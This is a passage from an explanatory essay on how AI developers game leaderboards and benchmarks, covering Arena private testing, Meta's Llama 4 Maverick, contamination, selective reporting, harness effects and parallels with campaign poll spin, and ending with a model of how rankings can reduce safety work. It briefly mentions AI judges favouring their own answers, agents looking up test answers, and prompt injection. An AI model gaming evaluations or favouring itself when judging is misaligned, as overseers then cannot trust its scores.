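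The total gain therefore depends heavily on how much the versions differ, and Singh and colleagues had to assume a figure for that difference. Their paper gives two estimates from simulations. In a summary box, the gain from testing 10 versions is roughly 100 points, while in the main text, the gain from testing 20 is about 50. Testing more versions cannot produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions, so the two estimates must come from different simulations. By the arithmetic above, the first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions, and the second about 27.

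This supports the main objection in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena, that the result depends largely on the assumed spread. LMArena ran its own simulation with identical versions, starting from real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The bell-curve calculation gives about 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's figure is plausible as an estimate of luck alone. It excludes any gain from choosing between versions that really differ. LMArena does not consider that gain a problem, because a benchmark should help people find the best model.

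Singh and colleagues disagree, arguing that developers often finish with several candidates of similar overall quality but different strengths. If a developer uses Arena scores to choose between them, it will release the one that best suits Arena's users, which may not be the best for other people. And if only some developers test this way, a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one. In one of their simulations, a developer whose models had a lower average score tested several versions and ranked above a better rival that had entered only one.

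LMArena also argues that luck disappears as a released model receives new votes. It does, but a developer announces its rank at launch, when the score still depends heavily on early votes, so a lucky score that lasts two weeks can still produce a headline. How much Meta gained from its 27 versions is unknown because neither Meta nor LMArena published the scores of the other 26.

### Access to users' questions and votes

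Developers that test more versions also receive more data. When Cohere went from one version on Arena to three, its share of user prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. LMArena said that it deliberately shows the best models more often because users prefer them, and that the largest developers often have several of the best models.

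LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of Arena, not 8.8%. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of "open". The smaller figure covers only fully open-source models and leaves out open-weight ones such as Llama. With both groups included, Singh and colleagues' own estimates add up to 38.6%.

Old questions are useful to developers because people keep asking similar ones. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer can train on old questions or use them to decide which kinds of training data to add.

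Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit of training on Arena data by training three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 23.5% of the time, compared with 42.7% for the 30% copy and 49.9% for the 70% copy. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, did not improve with Arena data (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, respectively).

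LMArena objected that ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions marked by an AI judge, is not the live leaderboard. ArenaHard scores correlate closely with Arena scores, but the correlation might be weaker for models trained on Arena data. The MMLU result suggests that the training taught the model little new knowledge. But clearer or more helpful answers would not raise an MMLU score either, so some of the gain could still be valuable to users.

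Arena's research later gave more direct evidence that training on its votes can raise a model's rank. In October 2026, Arena reported that training on five million votes, combined with scoring against written criteria, had lifted the image generator FLUX.2-dev to second place on its live text-to-image leaderboard. An image generator is a different kind of model, and the written criteria may account for part of the gain, but the result makes it hard to argue that access to votes gives no advantage. Whether that advantage counts as gaming depends on how well Arena's voters represent other users. The voters include many software developers, and a sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

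Singh and colleagues also criticized how Arena removed models. They found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while the official list of retired models had only 47 names. These removals were not gaming, because the operator made the decisions, not the developers. They affected open models somewhat more: 87.8% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

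Removing a model can distort the whole ranking, because the Bradley-Terry method uses old results to compare models that were never compared directly. Singh and colleagues simulated four models as users' questions gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. One model lost 90% of its comparisons with another on the first task but won most of them on the second. Removing that model halfway through kept its score from reflecting its later strength and changed the order of the other models. The simulation shows how the distortion arises, but the reversal between tasks was so extreme that the result gives little indication of how large the distortion was on Arena.

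### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in April 2025. In the launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Meta reported that "an experimental chat version" scored 1417 on LMArena. That version ranked second, but it was not the one that people could download.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick performed differently on LMArena than elsewhere. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, including the questions, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. That version fell to fifth when LMArena's adjustment for length and formatting was applied. The version Meta had released came 32nd when LMArena ranked it.

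LMArena's statement, quoted by Willison (2025), criticised Meta for not making it clear that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had called the version experimental, so it had partly disclosed the difference. This was still gaming, because Meta advertised the rank of a model its users could not get. If Meta had released that version, much of the customization would have been ordinary tuning to users' taste.

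The fall from second to 32nd makes the released model look worse than it was. Scores on the leaderboard were often very close, and even some of Anthropic's widely used models ranked below the older Qwen 2.5. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the model 15th of 101 at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points, four behind DeepSeek's V3. By these measures, Maverick was a good model but well short of second place. It did badly on long texts, answering 28.1% of questions correctly in a 120,000-token test, compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

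Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had been little involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand, but it is consistent with what LMArena found. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed the model's uneven quality to early technical problems at the services running it.

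According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved in the episode and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Meta's model was open-weight, so outsiders could run the released version and notice the difference within days. They could have made the same comparison with a proprietary model through its public service, but they could not have checked which version they were using.

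### xAI and the coding leaderboard

In July 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had used contractors to improve its Grok model's rank on LMArena's web-development leaderboard. The contractors worked through Scale AI's Outlier platform and allegedly supplied tasks that resembled those on the leaderboard, according to AI CERTs. Critics called this "hillclimbing", which means making repeated small changes to raise a particular score. LMArena's chief executive replied that collecting data through contractors was a normal part of developing a model.

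Both descriptions can be accurate. Web development is useful work, and training on it may make a model better at it for all users. The training becomes gaming if the contractors teach the model what Arena's voters like at first glance, such as attractive pages, without improving the underlying code. Telling these apart would require testing the model on web-development tasks from outside Arena, both before and after the training. The report establishes that xAI wanted a higher rank, but not how much of any gain was real.

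There is also no sign that the effort gave xAI a lasting benefit. By 9 January 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Z.ai and MiniMax held the top nine places on the web-development leaderboard. Rivals had released new models by then, so the effort may still have helped xAI for a while.

### Leaked answers and privileged access on fixed tests

The main worry with fixed-question benchmarks is contamination, when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. This can happen by accident, because developers train on huge collections of public text and code.

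SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task gives a model a reported bug in an open-source project, and hidden tests check whether the model's change to the code fixes it. The projects and the original human fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for contamination in which GPT-5 questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

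OpenAI also reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve reliably. It found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%), a sixth of the whole benchmark. The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct solutions for not matching a detail the task description left out, such as a function's name. A model that has seen the original fix may already know the name, so contamination can matter more than programming skill on these tasks.

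In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it later withdrew that recommendation. The top score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but about 30% of the tasks were broken, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%, so the best models must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. On others, a model would have had to infer an unstated requirement or remember it from training. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though much less than in SWE-bench Verified.

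None of this is evidence that a developer put test answers into its training data on purpose. But developers have little reason to look hard for those answers, because a developer that removes every trace of a benchmark from its data may lower its own score while its rivals keep theirs.

Keeping questions private avoids most accidental contamination, but a developer that can see them still has an advantage. The research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see all the problems, and the solutions to all but 50. Under the contract, Epoch could not reveal OpenAI's involvement without permission, which OpenAI gave only shortly before announcing results for its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians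 who wrote the problems had not known who was paying for them.

OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and there is no evidence that it broke this agreement. But access could still help, because a developer that knows what kinds of problems a benchmark contains can choose similar training data or pick the version of its model that does best on them. Epoch can use the 50 problems with withheld solutions to check for memorised answers, but they are less useful against these subtler advantages because OpenAI would still see the questions.

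OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch released a new version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems, which made earlier scores unreliable regardless of access. For a newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch promises in *FrontierMath* to offer everyone the solution-checking programs on the same terms, for a fee.

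### What Arena has changed

Arena first addressed the kind of mismatch between tested and released versions that had helped Meta. A developer that wants a model on the leaderboard before its public release must now confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release, and must release the model within two weeks of the score. Arena removes the model if the two versions differ. Once Arena has begun testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or withhold the score.

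The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) still let developers choose a public model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. The same model could therefore have behaved differently on Arena than elsewhere. Arena's current rules no longer mention this option.

Arena also marks the score of any model it has tested anonymously as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. In 2025, it planned to do so only if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, and to require 2,000 new votes. Arena now applies the label to more models but does not state how many votes are enough. The label warns readers that a high early score may be due to luck, but developers can leave it out of their announcements.

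Singh and colleagues had asked for five changes. Arena's current rules adopt them only in part:

| Recommendation | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives private scores only to the developer, which can withdraw a version during testing. |
| Limit the number of private versions, for example to three at once | Developers may test several versions, as far as capacity allows. |
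| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | There is no such requirement. |
| Choose comparisons that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some exceptions. |
| List all removed models | Arena keeps a public list. |

Other fixes address what voters reward, but they are incomplete. The adjustment for length and formatting did not originally cover emoji or a flattering tone. The July 2026 ranking for factual accuracy can help only when there is a clear fact to check, which excludes much creative writing and personal advice.

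Arena publishes its ranking code, so outsiders can check its calculations, but it releases only part of the vote data. The code also doesn't show how many private versions a developer tried before choosing one.

Developers could also game Arena's newer scoring methods. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a model's score before enough people have voted. Two months later, Arena reported that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than humans did. If an automatic score relies on such a judge, a developer could tune its model to what the judge rates highly instead of what users prefer.

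Private testing is still the easiest way to game a leaderboard. Arena allows up to four-fifths of its comparisons to include an unreleased model, and it shares the conversations from these tests with the developers. Arena could keep the benefits of early testing while publishing how many versions each developer tried and the votes each version received. Readers could then estimate how much of a new model's lead was likely to be luck.

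## How campaigns and developers present their standing

Campaigns and developers can both make themselves look stronger without inventing numbers. A campaign can release its best poll and keep the rest private, or spend heavily on whichever figure the party and the press are watching. A developer can highlight the benchmarks that favor its model, and either leave out rival models or use results from tests run under worse conditions for them. There is good evidence that developers' announcements are selective, but it is much harder to establish whether developers mean to mislead.

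### Expectations and internal polls

Campaigns often play down their chances before a primary because reporters judge the result against their expectations. Bill Clinton lost the 1992 New Hampshire primary to Paul Tsongas by about eight points. But many reporters had expected worse after weeks of scandal, and Clinton successfully presented second place as a comeback. Mutz's measure of horse-race spin counts gains as well as leads, so a candidate who beats expectations can score well without being ahead.

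Campaigns also release some of their internal polls, which they commission to plan strategy and usually keep private. *In defense of internal polling* (Askarinam, 2024) explains that a campaign may publish a lead to attract early donors, or a very close result to excite or frighten its supporters into giving. These tactics fit the two kinds of donor in Mutz's study, since a lead reassures hesitant donors and a narrow gap appeals to loyal ones.

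In December 2023, the campaign of Bernie Moreno, a Republican candidate for the US Senate in Ohio, released a poll that showed him leading the primary. Its memo also mentioned a weaker result from several months earlier, which the campaign had not published at the time. Comparing the two polls suggested that Moreno was gaining support. Donald Trump endorsed him about a week later, though the poll may have had nothing to do with it.

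Campaigns with several polls sometimes leak only the most favourable one, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, just as a developer can publish the best of several private Arena scores. But sampling luck can't explain the largest errors. Washington Monthly (2026) reported that someone leaked two of Jarrett Keohokalole's internal polls two days before a Hawaii congressional primary in August 2026. The early July poll showed him 8 points behind the incumbent, Ed Case, and the late July poll showed him 7 points ahead. Traders on the betting site Kalshi raised his chance of winning to 70%. Case won by 21 points.

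The poll was off by 28 points. In a poll of 500 people, sampling error rarely moves the gap between two candidates by more than about 9 points, so this poll probably reached the wrong voters or asked a loaded question, unless opinion changed suddenly. No independent pollster had surveyed the race, so reporters and traders had nothing to compare it with.

A large polling error doesn't prove spin, either. Polls linked to Abdul El-Sayed's campaign gave him double-digit leads in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary that summer, and he won by one point. But several late independent polls made a similar mistake. A pollster who worked for a group supporting El-Sayed later said he had underestimated turnout among older, poorer and rural voters.

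A campaign can also change the conditions of a poll until it gets a better result. David Crowley, a candidate for governor of Wisconsin, published polls in which he trailed by nearly 20 points. His pollster then asked people again after telling them more about the candidates, and assumed that more older people would vote. With both changes, the poll showed a tie. The campaign disclosed enough for readers to see how it produced the tie, but someone who saw only that result would have thought the race was much closer than the initial results suggested.

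The political analyst Nathan Gonzales, whom Askarinam quotes, says partisan pollsters need good data because campaigns base expensive decisions on their polls. Natalie Jackson, who works for a Democratic polling firm, says that every poll is meant to be accurate, but that a campaign is probably being strategic when it picks one to release. Askarinam therefore suggests reading a published internal poll as the candidate's plausible best case. It is sensible to read a developer's launch scores the same way.

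### The 2019–20 debate thresholds

The 2020 Democratic presidential primary is the clearest case of campaigns moving money to improve a published standing. To enter the first debates, in June 2019, a candidate needed either 1% in three approved polls or donations from 65,000 people. CNN (2019) reported that the donors had to include at least 200 people in each of 20 states. For the September debate, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) required both 130,000 donors and 2% in four polls.

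The DNC's debate rule counted donors regardless of how much they gave. Tom Perez, who chaired the DNC, said the rule would give small donors "a bigger voice", according to the Center for Public Integrity. The number of small donors had been a fair sign of popular support when nobody was trying to raise it. Once it was used to decide who could debate, campaigns began spending more to recruit donors than those donors gave, much as Goodhart's law would predict.

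Tim Ryan asked visitors to his website for $1 because he needed 65,000 donors. The Center for Public Integrity also found that another candidate offered to give $2 to charity for every new donor. By March, lesser-known candidates were asking for as little as $2, according to PBS NewsHour's *2020's underdogs battle for donors to get on debate stage* (2019).

Estimates of the cost of a new donor vary widely. Vice, citing *The New York Times*, reported that firms had quoted two campaigns $40 for each new $1 donor, five to ten times the usual price. By August, campaigns were offering between $50 and $200, according to AdExchanger's *Democrats Are Flooding Facebook With Ads*. Transparency USA's *A $60 Strategy to Make $1* (2019) cites an Associated Press report that campaigns were spending $60, and in some cases $90, to raise $1.

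At these prices, a candidate who had to buy every donor would have paid:

| Price of a new donor | 65,000 donors | 130,000 donors |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $2.6 million | $5.2 million |
| $90 | $5.9 million | $11.7 million |
| $150 | $9.8 million | $19.5 million |

Most candidates attracted many donors without advertising, so their costs were lower. The highest price mattered most to Tom Steyer, a billionaire who entered the race late and had few donors. AdExchanger calculated that paying $20 million for 130,000 donors would have been worth it to him. He had already met the polling requirement within two weeks, after buying more television advertising than any other candidate.

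Much of the money went to Facebook, which sells ads by auction. Reaching a thousand users usually cost $10 to $25, but the effective price rose as high as $100 for ads seeking donors, according to BloombergQuint's *Facebook Is Big Winner in Democrats’ 2020 Presidential Debates*. Statista's *Facebook advertising spending on the topic of debate by selected presidential candidates* (2019) shows that Julián Castro spent $1 million on Facebook ads about the debates between March and July 2019, and Cory Booker spent $881,000.

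The contest also displaced other work. One large liberal advocacy group stopped advertising for donors around the debates because prices were too high. In Campaigns & Elections' *Is the Chase for Small-Dollar Donors a Problem for 2020 Democrats?*, Shomik Dutta, an investor in political technology, said candidates were missing the chance to define their general-election opponent in the states that mattered. An analysis of Facebook spending supports his point, finding that most Democrats spent very little on advertisements that mentioned Trump. But candidates competing for the same nomination might have left Trump to the eventual winner anyway.

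The campaigns got something lasting for their money, because they could ask the same donors to give again. They were also buying a place in a nationally televised debate, which a candidate just below the threshold did not get. By contrast, a developer that drops from second to third on Arena still appears in the table. The debate rules are good evidence that campaigns will spend heavily on a number with little value of its own, but a leaderboard without a cut-off probably creates a weaker incentive.

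### Which benchmarks developers highlight

Developers have much more choice than the debate candidates did, because nobody requires them to report particular tests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied this choice with a dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25. They used Arena results and a list of notable models compiled at Stanford to select 11 prominent developers, seven from the United States and Europe and four from China. They read the main announcement for each of the developers' 139 model releases in 2025 and recorded every benchmark by hand.

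Of these releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they named 231 different benchmarks. Baack and colleagues counted minor variants of a test as one benchmark. They also compared what each benchmark's creators said it measured with how developers described it.

Of the benchmarks in the announcements, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Even the most popular benchmark, a set of problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. Someone comparing two new models would often have found few tests that both developers reported.

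These percentages are shares of benchmarks rather than of mentions, so they make the announcements look more different than they were. The 89 rarest benchmarks had one mention each. The ten most popular each appeared in about a quarter of the announcements or more, which implies over 200 mentions for those ten. Many announcements therefore combined a few familiar tests with others that rivals did not report.

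With enough tests to choose from, almost every developer can be first at something. Suppose ten equally good models take 20 benchmarks and chance alone decides who wins each. The probability that a particular model comes first at least once is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Real benchmarks overlap, so a strong model tends to win several related ones, and other models have less chance of winning any. Still, a developer that runs many benchmarks and highlights its wins will look better than it would if it reported all its results on a fixed list of benchmarks.

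Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI once put it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". The reasoning label is defensible, since programming problems require reasoning. But a reader who saw separate headings for coding and reasoning could easily have thought a model had passed two different kinds of test.

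Developers kept using Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, after errors in it were reported. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam came after this finding. Developers also created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own.

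None of the 231 benchmarks tested a model's safety. Baack and colleagues found none for racial or gender bias, for instance, or for resistance to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of a model. Developers usually put such results in a system card, a separate report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, which sometimes comes late or not at all. Baack and colleagues deliberately excluded these reports, so their finding covers only what developers advertise, and the developers may still have run safety tests.

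Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" to support their position in the market. Their data fit this but cannot prove that a developer chose a test because it flattered the model, since announcements omit the scores a developer obtained but did not publish. Proving cherry-picking would require the full internal results, or at least a list of tests the developer planned before it knew the scores.

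Developers also have innocent reasons for reporting different benchmarks. The dataset includes models that generate images, audio or video, which need different tests from a programming assistant. About 28% of the benchmarks only came out in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them. Dropping an old test that every good model passes also helps readers, because the test no longer distinguishes between those models.

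### Repeated attempts, missing rivals and a bad chart

Even on the same benchmark, a developer can give its own model an advantage by allowing it more attempts. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it published a chart of AIME scores in which Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The chart included results for the Grok models based on the most common answer from 64 attempts at each question, but no such result for o3-mini-high. On first attempts, o3-mini-high scored higher.

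Voting this way can greatly improve a score. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. With one attempt, it will usually be wrong. With 64 attempts, the right answer should appear about 26 times and each wrong one about 13 times, so the most common answer will be right more than nine times in ten.

The method is legitimate, and users can do the same if they are willing to pay for it, but xAI's chart was unfair because it used the method for only one side of the comparison. OpenAI employees complained, and Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, although those had compared OpenAI's own models with one another.

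A developer can avoid the problem by reporting both scores. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified with an ordinary setup and about 70% with a custom one, as Future AGI's *Coding Agent Harness Benchmarks* notes. The custom setup made several attempts at each task and submitted the most promising. Anthropic labelled the two results separately, so readers could compare the ordinary score with other models' ordinary scores.

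When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a chart in the video presentation showed the model scoring 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, almost six points above the 69.1% scored by OpenAI's older o3, but included no rival models. The closest competitor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, had been released two days earlier with a score of 74.5%, 0.4 points below GPT-5.

The chart was also badly drawn. The bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, at 52.8%, was taller than the bar for o3, at 69.1%. The o3 bar was the same height as another at 30.8%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "mega chart screwup", and the written announcement had a correct version. The percentages were printed on the bars, so a mistake is much more likely than an attempt to deceive. OpenAI did choose to leave rivals out of the chart, although a company may reasonably want to show existing customers what an upgrade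 offers.

### Scores from different setups

Many benchmarks now test agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. This makes comparisons harder because an agent's score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools, manages its memory and decides when it can retry or must stop.

*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) collected the developers' scores on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark for agents, for four models launched in one week of September 2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. These scores are not a reliable ranking because they did not come from one controlled test.

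The developers assembled their comparison tables from several places. Google and Meta took rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard and disclosed this in their published methods. OpenAI's table repeated whole groups of numbers from Anthropic's announcement. Marie sees nothing wrong with reusing a published score if the source is clear and the test conditions match. The risk is that a developer tests its new model with the latest harness and the highest reasoning setting, while its rivals' numbers come from older or cheaper runs.

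Some of the tables disagreed sharply:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Meta gave Claude Opus 5 almost twice the AutomationBench score that Anthropic did, so it is unlikely that Meta was simply trying to make its rivals look bad. The two companies probably used different versions of the test, or different tools, time limits or scoring. The effect on readers is much the same as that of spin, because they can't meaningfully compare scores across the two tables.

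### How much the harness matters

Several studies in 2026 tried to measure how much of a score comes from the harness. *HarnessTax*, published by Arena in September, found that changing the harness barely affected success rates, but that the cost of similar results differed by up to five times. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined seven models with three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the independent Pi. They ran all 21 combinations three times on the same 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, and cut off internet access on one benchmark to stop agents from looking up answers.

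Thirty tasks per benchmark are too few to rule out a difference of several points. A Shandong University study of nearly 500 tasks reached a similar result, according to *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026). The most elaborate and the simplest harness had success rates equivalent to within five percentage points, though a third harness did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome for a median of 13% of them, the same median as rerunning an unchanged setup.

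An overall score can hide opposite effects on different kinds of task. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 private tasks with Anthropic's harness and with a neutral one. The overall scores were almost equal, at 48.8% and 50.0%. But Anthropic's harness scored 9 points lower on tasks from software projects and nearly 24 points higher on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results, and there were 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs another test. If it holds, a developer could make its harness look very good by choosing a benchmark made up of the tasks it handles best.

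*How good is your harness?* reports a much larger effect. It statistically analyzes Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, and finds that choosing the best harness improves a score about as much as choosing the best model. This conflicts with *HarnessTax*, which used tasks from the same benchmark. *HarnessTax* may have found a smaller effect because it compared only three harnesses, all well developed, whereas a wider selection would include weak ones and make the choice matter more.

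The harness can still change the order of models when its average effect is small. The finance-software company Ramp tested models on programming tasks with their developers' own harnesses and with a generic one. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, picked out the models with the largest and smallest losses from the switch, including these four:

| Model | Developer's own harness | Generic harness |
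|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70.4% | 60.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 64.4% | 55.4% |

GPT-6.1 Terra was 2.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 when each model ran in its own developer's harness, but 10.6 points behind when both ran in the generic one. These are extreme cases, and chance probably exaggerates them. But only 1.7 points separated the top three DeepSWE scores in September 2026, so even a modest harness effect could have changed their order. Either setup can be fair, since the developer's harness shows what its customers can get and the generic one makes it easier to compare the models themselves.

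### What AI news reports

Benchmark spin matters more if journalists repeat it. The media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, quoted by Baack and colleagues, wrote in 2024 that industry sources tend to lead coverage of AI and that reporters often take their claims "at face value". João Magalhães and Rik Smit took a more moderate view in *Less Hype, More Drama* (2026), a close reading of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. They found that journalists treated AI's impact as inevitable but its exact course as open to dispute, and did not necessarily add to the hype.

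Neither work measures how often stories lead with a model's rank or how much space they give to safety findings. AI coverage has no equivalent yet of Patterson's breakdown of primary coverage, so the claim that AI news is mostly horse-race coverage depends on examples. Researchers could test it by coding a random sample of stories about model releases for rank, price, practical use and safety.

In October 2026, the technology site Gizmodo reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was "no longer the fourth best AI model in the world". The model had not changed, but the company Artificial Analysis had revised its Intelligence Index a week after the model's debut. Pearl (2026) explained in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that the revision moved Kimi from fourth to ninth.

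The article led with the ranking but also explained something about how it works. It reported that 60% of the new index used private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to prepare their models for the test. It also quoted the physicist Stephen Hsu, who thought that Chinese laboratories had simply given mathematics and science a lower priority. On safety, it mentioned Anthropic's warning that users can remove the refusals from open-weight models, but gave no safety results for Kimi.

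### Outside tests

Developers have less control over how their models are described when others test them too. Artificial Analysis calculates its own index, and several benchmarks have public leaderboards. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues tested new models on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The researchers called Google's Gemini 4 Neon a big improvement but still "overrated", and Claude Fable 5.2 smart but expensive.

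A buyer who distrusts a launch chart can often find an outside result within days or weeks. That is an advantage over the Hawaii primary, where the only published polls came from one campaign. But GDPx is a separate test, so its results can cast doubt on a developer's general claim to be ahead without showing whether any particular launch score was accurate.

Developers can also be selective about outside results. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, a day after Artificial Analysis revised its index. The second sentence of the announcement said the model ranked first on that index, which was true, and Google had not calculated the score itself. On Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents, Gemini 4 Carbon was second to Claude Opus 5.5. As outside rankings multiply, it becomes harder for developers to exaggerate any single score, but they can choose from more rankings to find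 one where they come first.

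## Why a visible ranking could reduce safety work, or increase it

In economic models, a ranking can reduce safety work, increase it, or leave it unchanged. The effect depends on whether work on ranked abilities makes safety work harder or easier, and on whether developers learn anything new about their rivals from the ranking.

### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and more on drilling the basic skills in the test.

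A developer is in a similar position if the public can see its models' rank but not its safety work. Let t<sub>1</sub> be its effort on ranked abilities, such as coding, and t<sub>2</sub> its effort on safety. The developer gains a for each unit of ranked effort, including any money or prestige that the ranking adds. It gains b for each unit of safety effort, for instance because it avoids lawsuits or because its staff care about safety. A simple version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's cost function is

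$$C = \frac{t_1^2 + t_2^2}{2} + k\,t_1 t_2$$

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the last. The number k lies between −1 and 1. Work on one task makes the other harder if k is positive and easier if k is negative.

The developer adds effort to each task until another unit would cost as much as it brings in. This gives two equations, a = t<sub>1</sub> + k·t<sub>2</sub> and b = t<sub>2</sub> + k·t<sub>1</sub>, and solving them for safety effort gives

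$$t_2 = \frac{b - ka}{1 - k^2}$$

The table keeps b at 1 and raises the reward for ranked work by half:

| How the tasks interact | Ranked effort, a = 1 | Ranked effort, a = 1.5 | Safety effort, a = 1 | Safety effort, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| They are independent (k = 0) | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| They help each other (k = −0.5) | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

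When the tasks compete, safety effort falls by half, and it would reach zero at a = 2. The developer values safety as much as before, but safety work now takes effort away from something more profitable. When the tasks help each other, the same increase in a raises safety effort by a sixth.

Even then, ranked effort grows faster than safety effort, so safety effort per unit of ranked effort falls from 1 to about 0.88. If more capable models need proportionately more safety work, a developer could do more safety work than before and still fall behind what its models need.

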